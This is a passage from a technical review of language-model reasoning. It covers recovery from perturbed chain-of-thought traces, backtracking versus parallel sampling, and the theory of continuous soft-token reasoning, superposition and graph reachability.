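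Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this written backtracking in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by tampering with correct traces from nine open reasoning models at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. For example, they added a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact, or replaced a step with text from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own damaged trace eight times. In most conditions, a majority of the eight continuations reached the correct answer on nearly every problem. Damage near the start did more harm, and larger models recovered better. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

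Expressions of doubt seem to matter for recovery. They became more frequent right after the tampering and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, the paraphrase kept the content but lost much of the hedging, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Recovery also takes extra tokens. A wrong step made the trace 9 to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth.

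These conditions favour backtracking, because every model could already solve every problem and the mistakes weren't its own. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, tested whether a model can recover from its own mistakes. They collected traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had reached a wrong answer on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and had the model continue from the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of each. Accuracy fell as the flawed beginning got longer. Wen and colleagues call this "Tunnel Vision" and say the model can't escape its early errors.

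That conclusion is too strong for reasoning models in general. Von Recum and colleagues tested the same small model, and it was the worst of their nine at recovering. QwQ-32B, a much larger model, recovered on 97% of the problems when they gave it the small model's damaged traces. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that training models to continue from failed beginnings makes them better at recovering from early mistakes.

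Still, a model's own mistakes are probably harder to notice than planted ones. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which also uses the 1.5-billion-parameter model, finds that errors often appear early and then spread through steps that each make sense locally. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found signs of errors in the models' hidden states that did not appear in the text. A simple classifier using hidden states separated correct traces from wrong ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 after the first step alone, while a classifier using the text scored 0.59. When asked, the models rated their confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

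The vector contains a signal of errors that is lost when the model picks a word, which seems to support feeding back hidden states. But Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors, and concluded that it is a symptom of poor reasoning and can't be used to redirect it. Some of the early signal may just reflect how hard the problem is.

Backtracking also leaves the abandoned attempt in the context. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that failed branches bias later reasoning even after the model backtracks, and that deleting them from the trace raises accuracy. This may partly explain why frequent backtracking is a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and found that isolated early corrections were often compatible with a right answer, whereas wrong traces more often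 had serious reversals clustered near the end. Hard problems could cause both the reversals and the wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that backtracking does harm.

A fairer test gives backtracking and independent attempts the same amount of computation. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on small models trained from scratch on two games, in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. One model learned from written records of a search, including dead ends. Another learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, succeeding if any was right. The backtracking model did better at Sudoku but worse at CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. There, it had copied the inefficient search in its training data. Reinforcement learning then consistently improved the backtracking models but had mixed effects on the models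 trained only on solutions.

On competition mathematics, a model often does better by starting again than by trying to repair what it has written, as one would expect if committing to earlier words hurts accuracy. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models on AIME 2025, and all three did better with a majority vote over independent traces than with repeated revision of one answer. Wen and colleagues likewise found that voting kept improving after more tokens had stopped helping a single long trace. These results also make voting a strong competitor to superposition.

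Exploring in words can also fail because the lines of reasoning are too similar. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examines a model trained by reinforcement learning to write two lines of reasoning side by side, and 62% of the pairs were near-duplicates. Reasoning in continuous tokens doesn't guarantee that a model keeps several answers open either. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks which multiple-choice answer such a model favours at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps before switching to another, and it was more accurate in those cases than in the rest.

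### The value of a definite choice

Once a model writes −3, the next step starts from exactly −3, without the small errors that were in the hidden state. Zou and colleagues argue that this exactness also reduces exploration. They cite results for Coconut, which beat discrete CoT on ProsQA, a logic task that requires search (97.0% versus 77.5%), but lost to it on GSM8K arithmetic. They explain this difference by arguing that both exactness and exploration depend on how certain the model is at each step.

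They measure certainty by the probability of the most likely token, which they call the Symbolic Index:

I = max pᵢ

How much noise a choice can withstand depends on the margin Δ between the two highest logits, because noise changes the top token only if it closes that gap. At temperature 1, the gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The second token can have at most the remaining probability, 1 − I, so

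Δ ≥ log(I / (1 − I))

In the route-finding example, "left" has a probability of 0.727. This guarantees a margin of 0.98, and the actual margin is 1.

For exploration, Zou and colleagues take as their ideal a model that gives each of b valid next steps the same probability, 1/b. They measure the departure from this ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a given I, the distribution closest to the ideal divides the remaining probability equally among the other options. This gives their trade-off theorem:

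D ≥ −log b − (1/b) [log I + (b − 1) log((1 − I)/(b − 1))]

The bound is zero when I = 1/b and grows without limit as I approaches 1. (This is the version proved in the paper's appendix. The main text prints a different formula, which fails for ten options and an index of 0.5.) With two options, like the signs at the first step of MNNS, both bounds are exact:

| Symbolic Index | Margin against noise | Divergence from equal weights |
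|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.61 |

The theorem is correct but nearly restates its definitions, since a distribution with a high peak can't also be flat. It applies to any set of probabilities, whether the model samples from them or uses them as weights in an average. To link it to discrete CoT, Zou and colleagues assume that models trained on single correct solutions produce sharply peaked probabilities. But a discrete model can give 2 and −2 equal probability and still have to write one of them, so each trace follows only one branch. The margin is then zero, and the slightest noise can determine the sign. Over many samples, the model explores both signs equally. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that sampling several traces adds exploration, and they limit their analysis to a single trace.

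Their experiments support the claim about noise. They added random noise to the hidden states of two small GPT-2 models. The discrete model's accuracy stayed level until the noise reached a threshold and then dropped sharply, while the Coconut model's accuracy declined from the lowest noise levels. The Coconut model lost accuracy faster on arithmetic than on ProsQA, as expected if searching tolerates imprecision better than calculating does.

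The evidence that certainty explains the difference between the tasks is weaker. The Coconut model's index was between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA, but each plot shows a single problem. A low index on arithmetic is also hard to interpret as useful exploration, because it may mean only that the hidden state was not set up to predict a word at that point.

Zou and colleagues recommend systems that adjust their certainty to the task, but a single task can require both uncertain and exact steps. In MNNS, it helps to leave the signs undecided, but the model must still compute 2 + 1 as exactly 3 in every branch that contains it. Soft tokens partly combine the two because they mix the exact embeddings of the running totals, although errors can still build up in the mixing weights.

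## Can one continuous trace replace many sampled ones?

Self-consistency guards against a bad early choice by repeating the whole reasoning, so a vote over 40 traces requires 40 runs. If a mixture can carry several lines of reasoning at once, one run might replace them. Gozeten and colleagues claim that a continuous trace that follows K lines in parallel should be as expressive as self-consistency with K traces. They prove versions of this claim for an idealised model, so whether it holds in practice depends on how closely real models and problems match that ideal.

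### One model run in three ways

Given a question X, a model assigns probabilities pₜ to the tokens in its vocabulary at step t. Base CoT2 feeds back a soft token, which is the average of all token embeddings weighted by pₜ. Multi-token sampling (MTS) feeds back the average embedding of K tokens drawn independently from pₜ, and discrete CoT is MTS with K = 1. All three methods end by picking one ordinary token as the answer. A later method, *Multiplex Thinking* (2026), also builds its continuous tokens from K independent draws.

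To compare the three, Gozeten and colleagues rely on what they call Assumption 1, which has two parts. The next-token probabilities depend only on the question and the last token, so the model never needs to look back at earlier steps. And if the last token is a mixture, the output is the same mixture of the outputs that its ingredients would have produced separately:

P(next | Σ pⱼeⱼ, X) = Σ pⱼ P(next | eⱼ, X)

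Feeding in 60% "yes" and 40% "no" must therefore give 0.6 times the probabilities that follow "yes" plus 0.4 times the probabilities that follow "no".

One step of reasoning then becomes a matrix multiplication. Let Mₜ be a table whose row j lists the next-token probabilities after token j. The mixture pₜ leads to

pₜ₊₁ = pₜMₜ

and the reasoning is a Markov chain, a process whose future depends only on its present state. The table can differ from step to step, as it must in MNNS, where each step handles a different number.

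### The same answers on average

Suppose a model has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and takes one reasoning step before it answers. Its first token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and its answer depends on that token.

| First token | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| no | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In discrete CoT, 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of traces pass through "yes" and then answer "yes", and 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% pass through "no" and then answer "yes", so 62% of its answers are "yes". Base CoT2 feeds in the mixture (0.6, 0.4), and under the assumption it outputs (0.62, 0.38) after a single run. MTS with K = 4 might draw "yes" three times and "no" once, then feed in (0.75, 0.25), which gives a 72.5% chance of answering "yes". Other draws give other chances, and the average over many runs is again 62%.

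Proposition 2 extends this to chains of any length. Base CoT2 computes

pₘ = p₁M₁M₂⋯Mₘ₋₁

exactly. In discrete CoT, the chance of being at token k after the next step is a sum over all tokens j: the chance of being at j times the chance of moving from j to k. That is the same multiplication. In MTS, the K draws have proportions fₜ that equal pₜ on average, and the next output is fₜMₜ. Multiplying by a fixed table is linear, so the average of fₜMₜ is pₜMₜ, and the argument repeats at every step.

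A single answer drawn from the final probabilities is therefore equally likely to be correct with all three methods. The advantage of base CoT2 is that one run gives the entire final distribution, which discrete CoT can only estimate from many traces. In a vote over discrete traces, each answer's share approaches its probability in pₘ as the number of traces grows. Taking the most probable answer from base CoT2 is therefore equivalent to a vote over an unlimited number of traces.

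Base CoT2 also shares the weakness of voting. If the right answer in the example is "no", a vote over many samples returns "yes", and so does base CoT2 every time. Four independent samples would include a "no" 85% of the time, so pass@4 would be high even though voting failed. Gozeten and colleagues suggest that a continuous trace might also emulate best-of-N sampling, in which a scorer picks the best of N answers. Under their own assumption it can't, because the mixture reflects only how often each answer occurs, not which is better.

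### How many discrete traces is one MTS trace worth?

MTS estimates pₘ with some error, because its draws are random. Proposition 3 compares that error with the error of K independent discrete traces.

In the example, let μ = 0.62 be the true share of "yes" answers. With four discrete traces, the observed share has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/4, or 0.059. With MTS, the four final draws all come from one mixture. If that mixture happens to contain too much "yes", it tilts all four of them. The proof adds the randomness of the mixture to the randomness of the final draws and gets

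μ(1 − μ)/K + (K − 1)σ²/K²

Here σ² measures how much the first token affects the chance of answering "yes". That chance is 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.4, so σ² = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7² ≈ 0.118. The second term is then 0.022, and the total variance is 0.081.

A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean μ varies most when it is always either 0 or 1, so σ² can't exceed μ(1 − μ). The squared error of MTS is therefore at most 2 − 1/K times that of K independent traces. For K = 4 the limit is 1.75, and the ratio in the example is 1.37. One MTS trace in the example is as accurate as 2.9 discrete traces, and the bound guarantees at least 2.3. For large K, the guaranteed number of traces approaches K/2.

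Averaging N separate MTS traces divides the squared error by N. To get within ε of pₘ with high probability, MTS needs on the order of 1/(Kε²) traces, whereas discrete CoT needs on the order of 1/ε².

This calculation assumes K draws at the last step of each MTS trace, but Gozeten and colleagues draw only one answer there. To get the benefit, a user has to draw several answers or read the final probabilities directly. Reading the probabilities cuts the variance in the example to 0.029. Averaging the final probabilities of four discrete traces gives the same variance, so with a single reasoning step, the only gain from MTS is that it takes one run instead of four.

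The proof then extends the bound to longer chains, and there it has a gap. From the second step on, the K draws come from a mixture that they share, so they are no longer independent, and the proof leaves out the covariance between them. A chain in which every token simply repeats itself satisfies Assumption 1 and breaks the bound. After t rounds of drawing, the squared error of MTS is

K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵗ)

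times that of K independent traces. With K = 2, this is 1.5 after two rounds, exactly the limit, and 1.75 after three. With K = 4, it reaches 3.77 after ten rounds, and one MTS trace is then worth hardly more than one discrete trace. Whenever all K draws happen to agree, the other options are gone for good, much as a gene variant can disappear from a small population by chance.

The damage depends on how long the effects of early choices last. If the yes/no model kept taking steps with the same table, the ratio would level off at about 1.58, because each step partly erases the effect of the one before. In a task where the first choice decides the answer, later steps don't erase its effect. Those are the tasks where mixtures should be used, according to the parallelism argument. Base CoT2 avoids this problem because it samples nothing before the answer.

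### Transformers are not linear

Nothing in the design of a transformer makes it obey the mixture rule. Normalisation layers divide a vector by its length, attention exponentiates its scores, and the feed-forward layers apply nonlinear functions. Even if all of these happened to behave linearly, the final softmax would not. The logits for a mixture would then be the average of the separate logits, and averaging logits multiplies probabilities:

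P(next | Σ pⱼeⱼ, X) ∝ Π P(next | eⱼ, X)^pⱼ

In the yes/no example, this multiplicative rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.62. The gap widens when the lines of reasoning give very different probabilities. Suppose one line gives three possible next tokens x, y and z the probabilities 0.9, 0.001 and 0.099, and another gives them 0.001, 0.9 and 0.099. An equal mixture under Assumption 1 puts 45% on x, 45% on y and 10% on z. Because each line gives almost no probability to the other's most likely token, the multiplicative rule puts 62% on z, which is unlikely under both lines.

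Something like this happens in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, put soft tokens in the blanks of four such models without retraining them. For 70 short prompts with two to four blanks, they also ran every combination of ordinary tokens to calculate each rule's prediction. All four models came closer to the multiplicative rule. The output of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 0.04 from the multiplicative prediction and 0.21 from the additive one.

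An early measurement on an ordinary left-to-right model gives more favourable but limited evidence. In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) fed Llama-2-7B weighted averages of three tokens and compared the output with the same weighted average of the three separate outputs. The mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed at or above 0.6 for ten steps. They considered this linear enough for short texts and limited their method to ten tokens because the agreement weakened later. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so the approximation can be rough even within that limit.

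The approximation may also be least reliable when there is the most to explore. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains soft tokens as a shortcut for adding up all possible written paths, which would take too much computation to do directly. Applying a linear approximation at each step collapses the sum into a single chain of soft tokens. According to the paper, this fails when the probabilities are particularly spread out. The approximation is safe when one token has 99% of the probability, which leaves little to explore, but unreliable when ten tokens are equally likely.

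Some mixtures are impossible for a model to output at all. Because a hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, the output layer cannot represent every distribution, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck and described in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "woman" and "man", whose output vectors form a parallelogram. If "king" plus "woman" equals "queen" plus "man", the logits obey the same equation, and so

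P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

If "king" and "woman" each had more than 25%, the product on the left would exceed 1/16. "Queen" and "man" would then need more than 50% between them, and the total would pass 100%. So if one line of reasoning leads to "king" and another to "woman", the model can't satisfy Assumption 1, which requires it to give each word half the probability.

Training can make a model follow the rule more closely on the mixtures it will receive. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues distinguish forced superposition, in which a program builds the mixture from token embeddings, from learned superposition, which emerges when a model trains on a task that rewards parallel exploration. Soft Thinking uses forced superposition on a model that was never trained on mixtures. CoT2 also builds its mixtures from embeddings, but it trains the model on them, so the assumption is more plausible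 for CoT2.

### Which first step went with which second?

Suppose a problem has two valid lines of reasoning, A then B and C then D, and the model assigns them equal probability. Half of the discrete traces will be A then B, and the other half C then D. Base CoT2 produces a first soft token that is half A and half C, and a second that is half B and half D. It would produce the same two soft tokens if the valid lines were instead A then D and C then B.

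| Valid lines | First soft token | Second soft token |
|---|---|---|
| A then B, C then D | half A, half C | half B, half D |
| A then D, C then B | half A, half C | half B, half D |
| All four combinations | half A, half C | half B, half D |

Each soft token records the weight of every option at its step, but the pair doesn't record which option at the first step goes with which option at the second. If A is "assume n is even" and B is "so n² is even", while C and D are the same statements for odd numbers, a later step could combine the assumption that n is even with the conclusion that n² is odd.

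Assumption 1 avoids the problem by requiring the last token to contain everything later steps need, as the running total does in MNNS. When the history matters, each token has to include it, so "B, reached from A" and "B, reached from C" need separate tokens, and the vocabulary grows with the number of possible histories. Attention might recover some of the pairing from the intermediate vectors at earlier positions, but CoT2's training targets don't require this because they specify the weights one step at a time.

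Independent traces preserve the pairing automatically. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) argues that the mixture of tokens in Soft Thinking, by contrast, may not preserve the diversity found in a set of complete rationales. Wu and colleagues found that the model mainly follows the most probable token in the mixture, which would make it even less likely to preserve that diversity.

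Shen and colleagues had to deal with the missing pairing when they used mixtures to write several drafts of a text with the computation needed for one. Their program stores each draft separately and feeds the model an average of the drafts' last tokens. The model returns a single list of next tokens for all the drafts, with no indication of which token continues which draft. The program matches tokens to drafts using tables of how often short word sequences occur in 200,000 documents. This works for autocompletion, where the last few words of a draft help predict the next one. Such tables would be much less help in matching the steps of a proof.

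Diffusion models face the same difficulty when they fill several blanks at once. Kawamura and colleagues use a prompt that allows either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". When a model predicts the two words independently, "Harry Wars" can be the most likely answer. When they fed soft tokens back for another round, the probabilities shifted towards "Harry Potter". They attribute this to the multiplicative rule, under which a word loses most of its probability if it fits badly with any heavily weighted candidate elsewhere. Here the departure from Assumption 1 is useful because it restores consistency, but it does so by favouring one option, which is unhelpful when the aim is to keep both open.

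### Averaging can't solve MNNS

Under Assumption 1, base CoT2 reproduces the average of many discrete traces but cannot improve on it, and MNNS requires more than that average. For the list 2, 1, 4, the mixture before the last step contains the running totals −3, −1, 1 and 3 in equal parts. This example assumes that the model handles each total separately, as well as it can.

| Running total | After adding 4 | After subtracting 4 | Best choice |
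|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −7 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | −5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | −1 | 7 |

By the mixture rule, the output gives a probability of 25% to each of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The right answer, 1, is no more likely than if the model guessed the first two signs, and a vote would tend towards a four-way tie.

Improving the last step doesn't help as long as the rule holds. To give 1 with certainty for the mixture, the model would have to give 1 with certainty for every total in it, including 3, even though neither 3 + 4 nor 3 − 4 equals 1. It could do that only by working out the answer from the question and ignoring the running totals, which would make the reasoning steps useless.

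In its last step, the model must compare all the totals and keep the smallest non-negative one. This comparison breaks the mixture rule, so Propositions 2 and 3 don't cover it. Gozeten and colleagues present MNNS as a case where Assumption 1 holds. It does hold at the intermediate steps, where each total splits in two regardless of the others, but it fails at the last step, which produces the answer.

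A continuous trace that ends with a comparison resembles best-of-N sampling with a perfect scorer, which is much stronger than a vote. On MNNS, the discrete model needs several attempts to match one run of CoT2, and Gozeten and colleagues say these pass@k results agree with the intuition behind Proposition 3. But a CoT2 model that solves MNNS by superposition must violate the assumption that proposition depends on.

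Sampling could use the same comparison. A program could draw four traces with random first signs and keep the smallest non-negative total. It would be right 68% of the time on this list, or 94% with ten traces. The comparison is unusually easy in MNNS because it only involves checking which total is smaller. For most problems, comparing finished answers requires a verifier, and comparing half-finished lines of reasoning is harder still.

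### A transformer that compares totals

Proposition 1 shows that a transformer with a single layer can carry every running total and make the final comparison. The construction represents a total s by two numbers, cos(ωs) and sin(ωs), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle ωs. Adding d to the total turns the point by a further ωd, which takes only multiplication and addition:

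cos(ω(s + d)) = cos(ωs) cos(ωd) − sin(ωs) sin(ωd)

sin(ω(s + d)) = sin(ωs) cos(ωd) + cos(ωs) sin(ωd)

Subtracting d turns the point the other way.

The chain starts from a total of zero. At each step, the attention part of the layer uses position codes to fetch the next number in the list. The feed-forward part is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks from which a router picks the one built for that step. This network makes two copies of all the pairs stored so far, turns one copy forwards and the other backwards, and writes them to separate places in the vector. The number of pairs doubles at each step, until the vector contains a pair for every combination of signs.

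After the last number, attention fetches the arrow that marks the end of the question, and the router selects a network that reads off the answer. This works because ω is small enough to keep every total within a quarter turn of zero. The sine is then negative exactly when the total is negative, and smaller positive totals have larger cosines. For the list 2, 1, 4, ω = 0.2 is small enough.

| Total | Cosine | Sine |
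|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

The network multiplies each cosine by a steep sigmoid of the sine, which is close to 1 when the sine is positive and close to 0 when it is negative. This removes −1 and the other negative totals. A very sharp softmax then selects the largest remaining cosine, which belongs to the total 1.

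The published filter mishandles a total of exactly zero, because the sine is then 0 and the sigmoid of 0 is one half, however steep the sigmoid is. For the list 1, 1, 2, the total 0 would score 0.5 and rank below the total 2, whose cosine is always above 0.7 here. Lowering the threshold slightly fixes this, so the proposition still holds.

The vectors in this construction are closer to hidden-state thoughts than to the usual soft tokens. A number's embedding uses only the first two content coordinates, so no average of such embeddings could fill the coordinates that store the other pairs. Each line of reasoning has its own coordinates, which keeps the totals separate and lets the last step compare them one by one. Propositions 2 and 3 concern averages of token embeddings, so Proposition 1 differs from them in the kind of vector as well as the kind of last step.

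The separate places also make the vector very wide. For n numbers there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs with two coordinates each, plus n + 2 coordinates for position codes, which gives

d = 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 2

| Numbers in the list | Combinations of signs | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 38 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,060 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 4,109 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,174 |

A vector with 4,096 entries, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, is large enough for ten input numbers but slightly too small for eleven. For n input numbers, the chain has n steps plus one to read off the answer, and each step does the work of up to 2ⁿ traces. The construction replaces repeated runs with extra dimensions. This can even increase the total computation, because an ordinary dense layer multiplies a vector of width d by matrices with d² entries. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the work, whereas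 doubling the number of traces only doubles it. Specialised code could reduce the work by skipping the zeros that make up most of the construction's matrices.

Trained networks can find more compact solutions. On lists of four numbers, Gozeten and colleagues get good results with 32 dimensions, six fewer than the construction needs. In principle, much larger savings are possible when the numbers are small, because many combinations of signs give the same total. Twenty numbers between 1 and 9 have over a million sign combinations, but every total lies between −180 and 180. A vector with one coordinate for each possible total would need only 361 coordinates. It would lose nothing needed for later steps, because the totals that can follow depend only on the current total and the remaining numbers.

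When the numbers are large, the totals rarely coincide, and this saving disappears. Deciding whether the best total is exactly zero is then the partition problem, which is NP-complete. If someone could efficiently build a transformer that solved it in n steps, and whose size grew only polynomially with the input length, running it would take polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP. Superposition therefore helps most when many histories merge into few states, because one vector can then represent a very large number of traces without storing each one.

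## Which problems take fewer continuous steps, and which need sampling?

Histories merge in this way in directed graph reachability, the problem of finding which nodes in a network can be reached by following one-way links. Many routes may lead to the same node, and the search can continue from there without knowing which one was taken. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with only two layers can solve this problem in continuous tokens. The number of steps depends on how far apart the nodes are, not on how many routes connect them.

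### A search held in one vector

In their version, the prompt lists the edges of a graph, each as a source node, a target node and an end-of-edge marker. It then gives two candidate nodes and a root. The model has to pick the one candidate that can be reached from the root.

Suppose a graph has the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, D→G and H→C, and the task is to find which of two candidates, G or H, can be reached from the root R. No edge leads into H, so the answer is G. A model that follows a single route in words has to choose between A and B first, and if it chooses A, it reaches a dead end at C.

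In the construction, each node has its own token, and the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If V_c is the set of nodes reachable from the root within c steps, and u_v is the embedding of node v, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over the nodes v in V_c

| Step | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1 |
| 1 | R, A, B | 0.58 |
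| 2 | R, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| 3 | R, A, B, C, D, G | 0.41 |

The first layer copies the source and target of each edge into the vector at its end-of-edge marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it already contains and adds the targets to itself. At the second step of the example, the thought contains R, A and B, so it attends to the five edges that leave them. C receives a double share because both A and B lead to it. The feed-forward network then removes any weight below a small threshold and makes the rest equal, and normalisation restores the vector's length to 1. After the third step, the model compares the weights of the two candidates, which are 0.41 for G and 0 for H.

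These thoughts are hidden states, but they closely resemble soft tokens. The last thought points in the same direction as an equal average of six embeddings and is √6 (about 2.4) times as long.

The same parameters work for every graph up to a maximum size. The vector must have more than three numbers per vocabulary token, although Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular embeddings would need fewer. Precision also matters more as the search reaches more nodes. When the thought contains 1,000 nodes, each has a weight of only 0.03, which the model must still distinguish from zero.

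### How many steps would words need?

The continuous search takes D steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of edges on a shortest route between two nodes. For discrete CoT with a fixed number of layers, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 construction by Merrill and Sabharwal that takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. On a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, the continuous search takes ten steps and the discrete construction takes on the order of a million.

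The n² figure comes from the best construction they knew of. They leave a lower bound on the number of discrete steps to future work, so their theorem doesn't prove that discrete CoT needs more steps than continuous CoT.

Lower bounds do exist for simplified models. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that when each attention head reads exactly one position, reachability requires a number of written tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. They also give a method that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. *Reasoning about Reasoning* gives a similar bound, assuming limited bandwidth. In its tests, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly linearly with the size of the problem.

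Both bounds limit how much a model can read in one step, but the continuous construction has no such limit. Its second layer reads every relevant edge at once. A strict comparison would have to give the discrete model the same kind of attention.

The advantage also depends on the shape of the graph. A single chain of 1,000 nodes has a diameter of 999, so a continuous search takes about as many steps as writing down the nodes. Continuous search helps most on graphs that branch widely and have short routes.

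Some kinds of hidden computation need fewer than D steps. A looped transformer applies the same layers to all positions repeatedly, without adding tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that such a model can solve reachability in a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. The model keeps a table of which nodes lead to which, and each loop joins known routes end to end, which doubles the distance covered. A route of 1,024 edges takes about ten doublings. Coconut can't use this method directly, because each of its steps adds a single vector and leaves the earlier positions unchanged.

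Small graphs may not need any reasoning steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can solve reachability on graphs of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes, which is 64 nodes for 32 layers.

Trained networks don't necessarily learn the doubling method. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a looped model on routes of one to five edges, and the model needed at least N loops for a route of N edges. With enough loops, its accuracy was perfect on routes of up to eight edges but fell to chance at ten.

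### How training keeps several routes open

Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA problems with routes of three or four edges. The Coconut model solved almost all of them. A discrete model of the same size solved about 75%, where guessing gives 50%, and one with 12 layers solved 83%. The discrete models learned to write only the correct route, so they had about as many steps as the Coconut model, too few to write out a wider search. The result shows that the Coconut model does better with about the same number of steps, but it doesn't test the n²-step method.

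The Coconut training data also contained only one correct route per problem, so it is unclear why the model would learn to keep other routes open. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, addresses this by analysing training in two stages. The model first learns to generate thoughts, then learns to turn the last thought into an answer.

The first stage depends on a number μ, which they call the index-matching logit. It measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that leave the nodes it contains. At μ = 0, the model ignores the edges. As training proceeds, μ changes at a rate proportional to

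d* − F(μ)

Here d* is the number of edges from the current thought into the correct next node. F(μ) is the same count averaged over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model gives each node.

In the example, the correct route is R→B→D→G. At the second step, one edge leads from the thought into D and two lead into C. With μ = 0, the formula gives F = 0.70, which is less than d* = 1, so μ grows until F reaches 1 at μ = 1.15. The model then gives C a probability of 23% and D 12%. μ stays bounded because a much larger value would cause a large loss whenever the correct route went through D. At μ = 10, for example, C would have a probability of almost 99% and D 0.3%.

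If the correct route went through C, the node with the most incoming edges, μ would grow without limit. It also grows without limit under another training objective, which rewards the total probability of all the reachable nodes. A model can satisfy that objective by putting all the probability on C.

The analysis simplifies the problem by covering one graph with shuffled node names, assuming that the first layer already copies edges correctly, and replacing softmax attention with a linear version. With linear attention, the fed-back vector contains C and D in the ratio 2:1 for any positive μ, so a large μ wouldn't remove D. A bound on μ matters more with softmax attention, which exponentiates its scores, and for that case Zhu and colleagues rely on intuition and experiment.

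The experiment measured the gap between the attention scores of edges leaving the newest nodes and those of other edges. The gap rose for about 125 passes through the training data and then levelled off near 60, as the theory predicts. The model learned to favour the newest edges much faster at later steps, and it did so at the third and fourth thoughts before it had trained on more than two. The trained model answered 96.2% of test questions correctly. The gap shows that the model attends more to the newest edges, but not how evenly it divides its attention among them.

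In the second stage, each node's score is the sum of a part proportional to its weight in the last thought and a bonus if it is a candidate. G gets both parts, C gets only the first and H gets only the second. Zhu and colleagues prove that training strengthens both parts in a fixed ratio. On a new graph, the right candidate scores highest as long as no other node's weight in the thought exceeds its own by more than happened in training. In the experiment, both parts grew quickly and stabilised after about five passes through the data, whereas in the theory they grow forever.

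### Depth and size

Reachability is one calculation with many parts that can be done at the same time. Xu and Sato, in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, generalise this with computation graphs. Each node in a graph is an input or an operation, and the edges show which results each operation uses. The graph's size is its number of nodes. Its depth is the number of operations on the longest route through it, from input to output.

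Consider the expression

(1 + 2) × (3 + 4) + (5 + 6) × (7 + 8)

It has seven operations but a depth of three, because all four inner sums can be done at once, then both products, then the last sum. Xu and Sato prove that discrete CoT can evaluate such a graph in a number of steps proportional to its size, writing one result per step. Hidden-state reasoning, which they call latent thought, can do it in a number of iterations proportional to its depth. Their definition includes both Coconut and looped transformers. A balanced expression with 1,024 numbers has 1,023 operations and a depth of ten. If every operation needs the result of the previous one, depth and size are nearly equal, so latent thought has no advantage in the number of steps.

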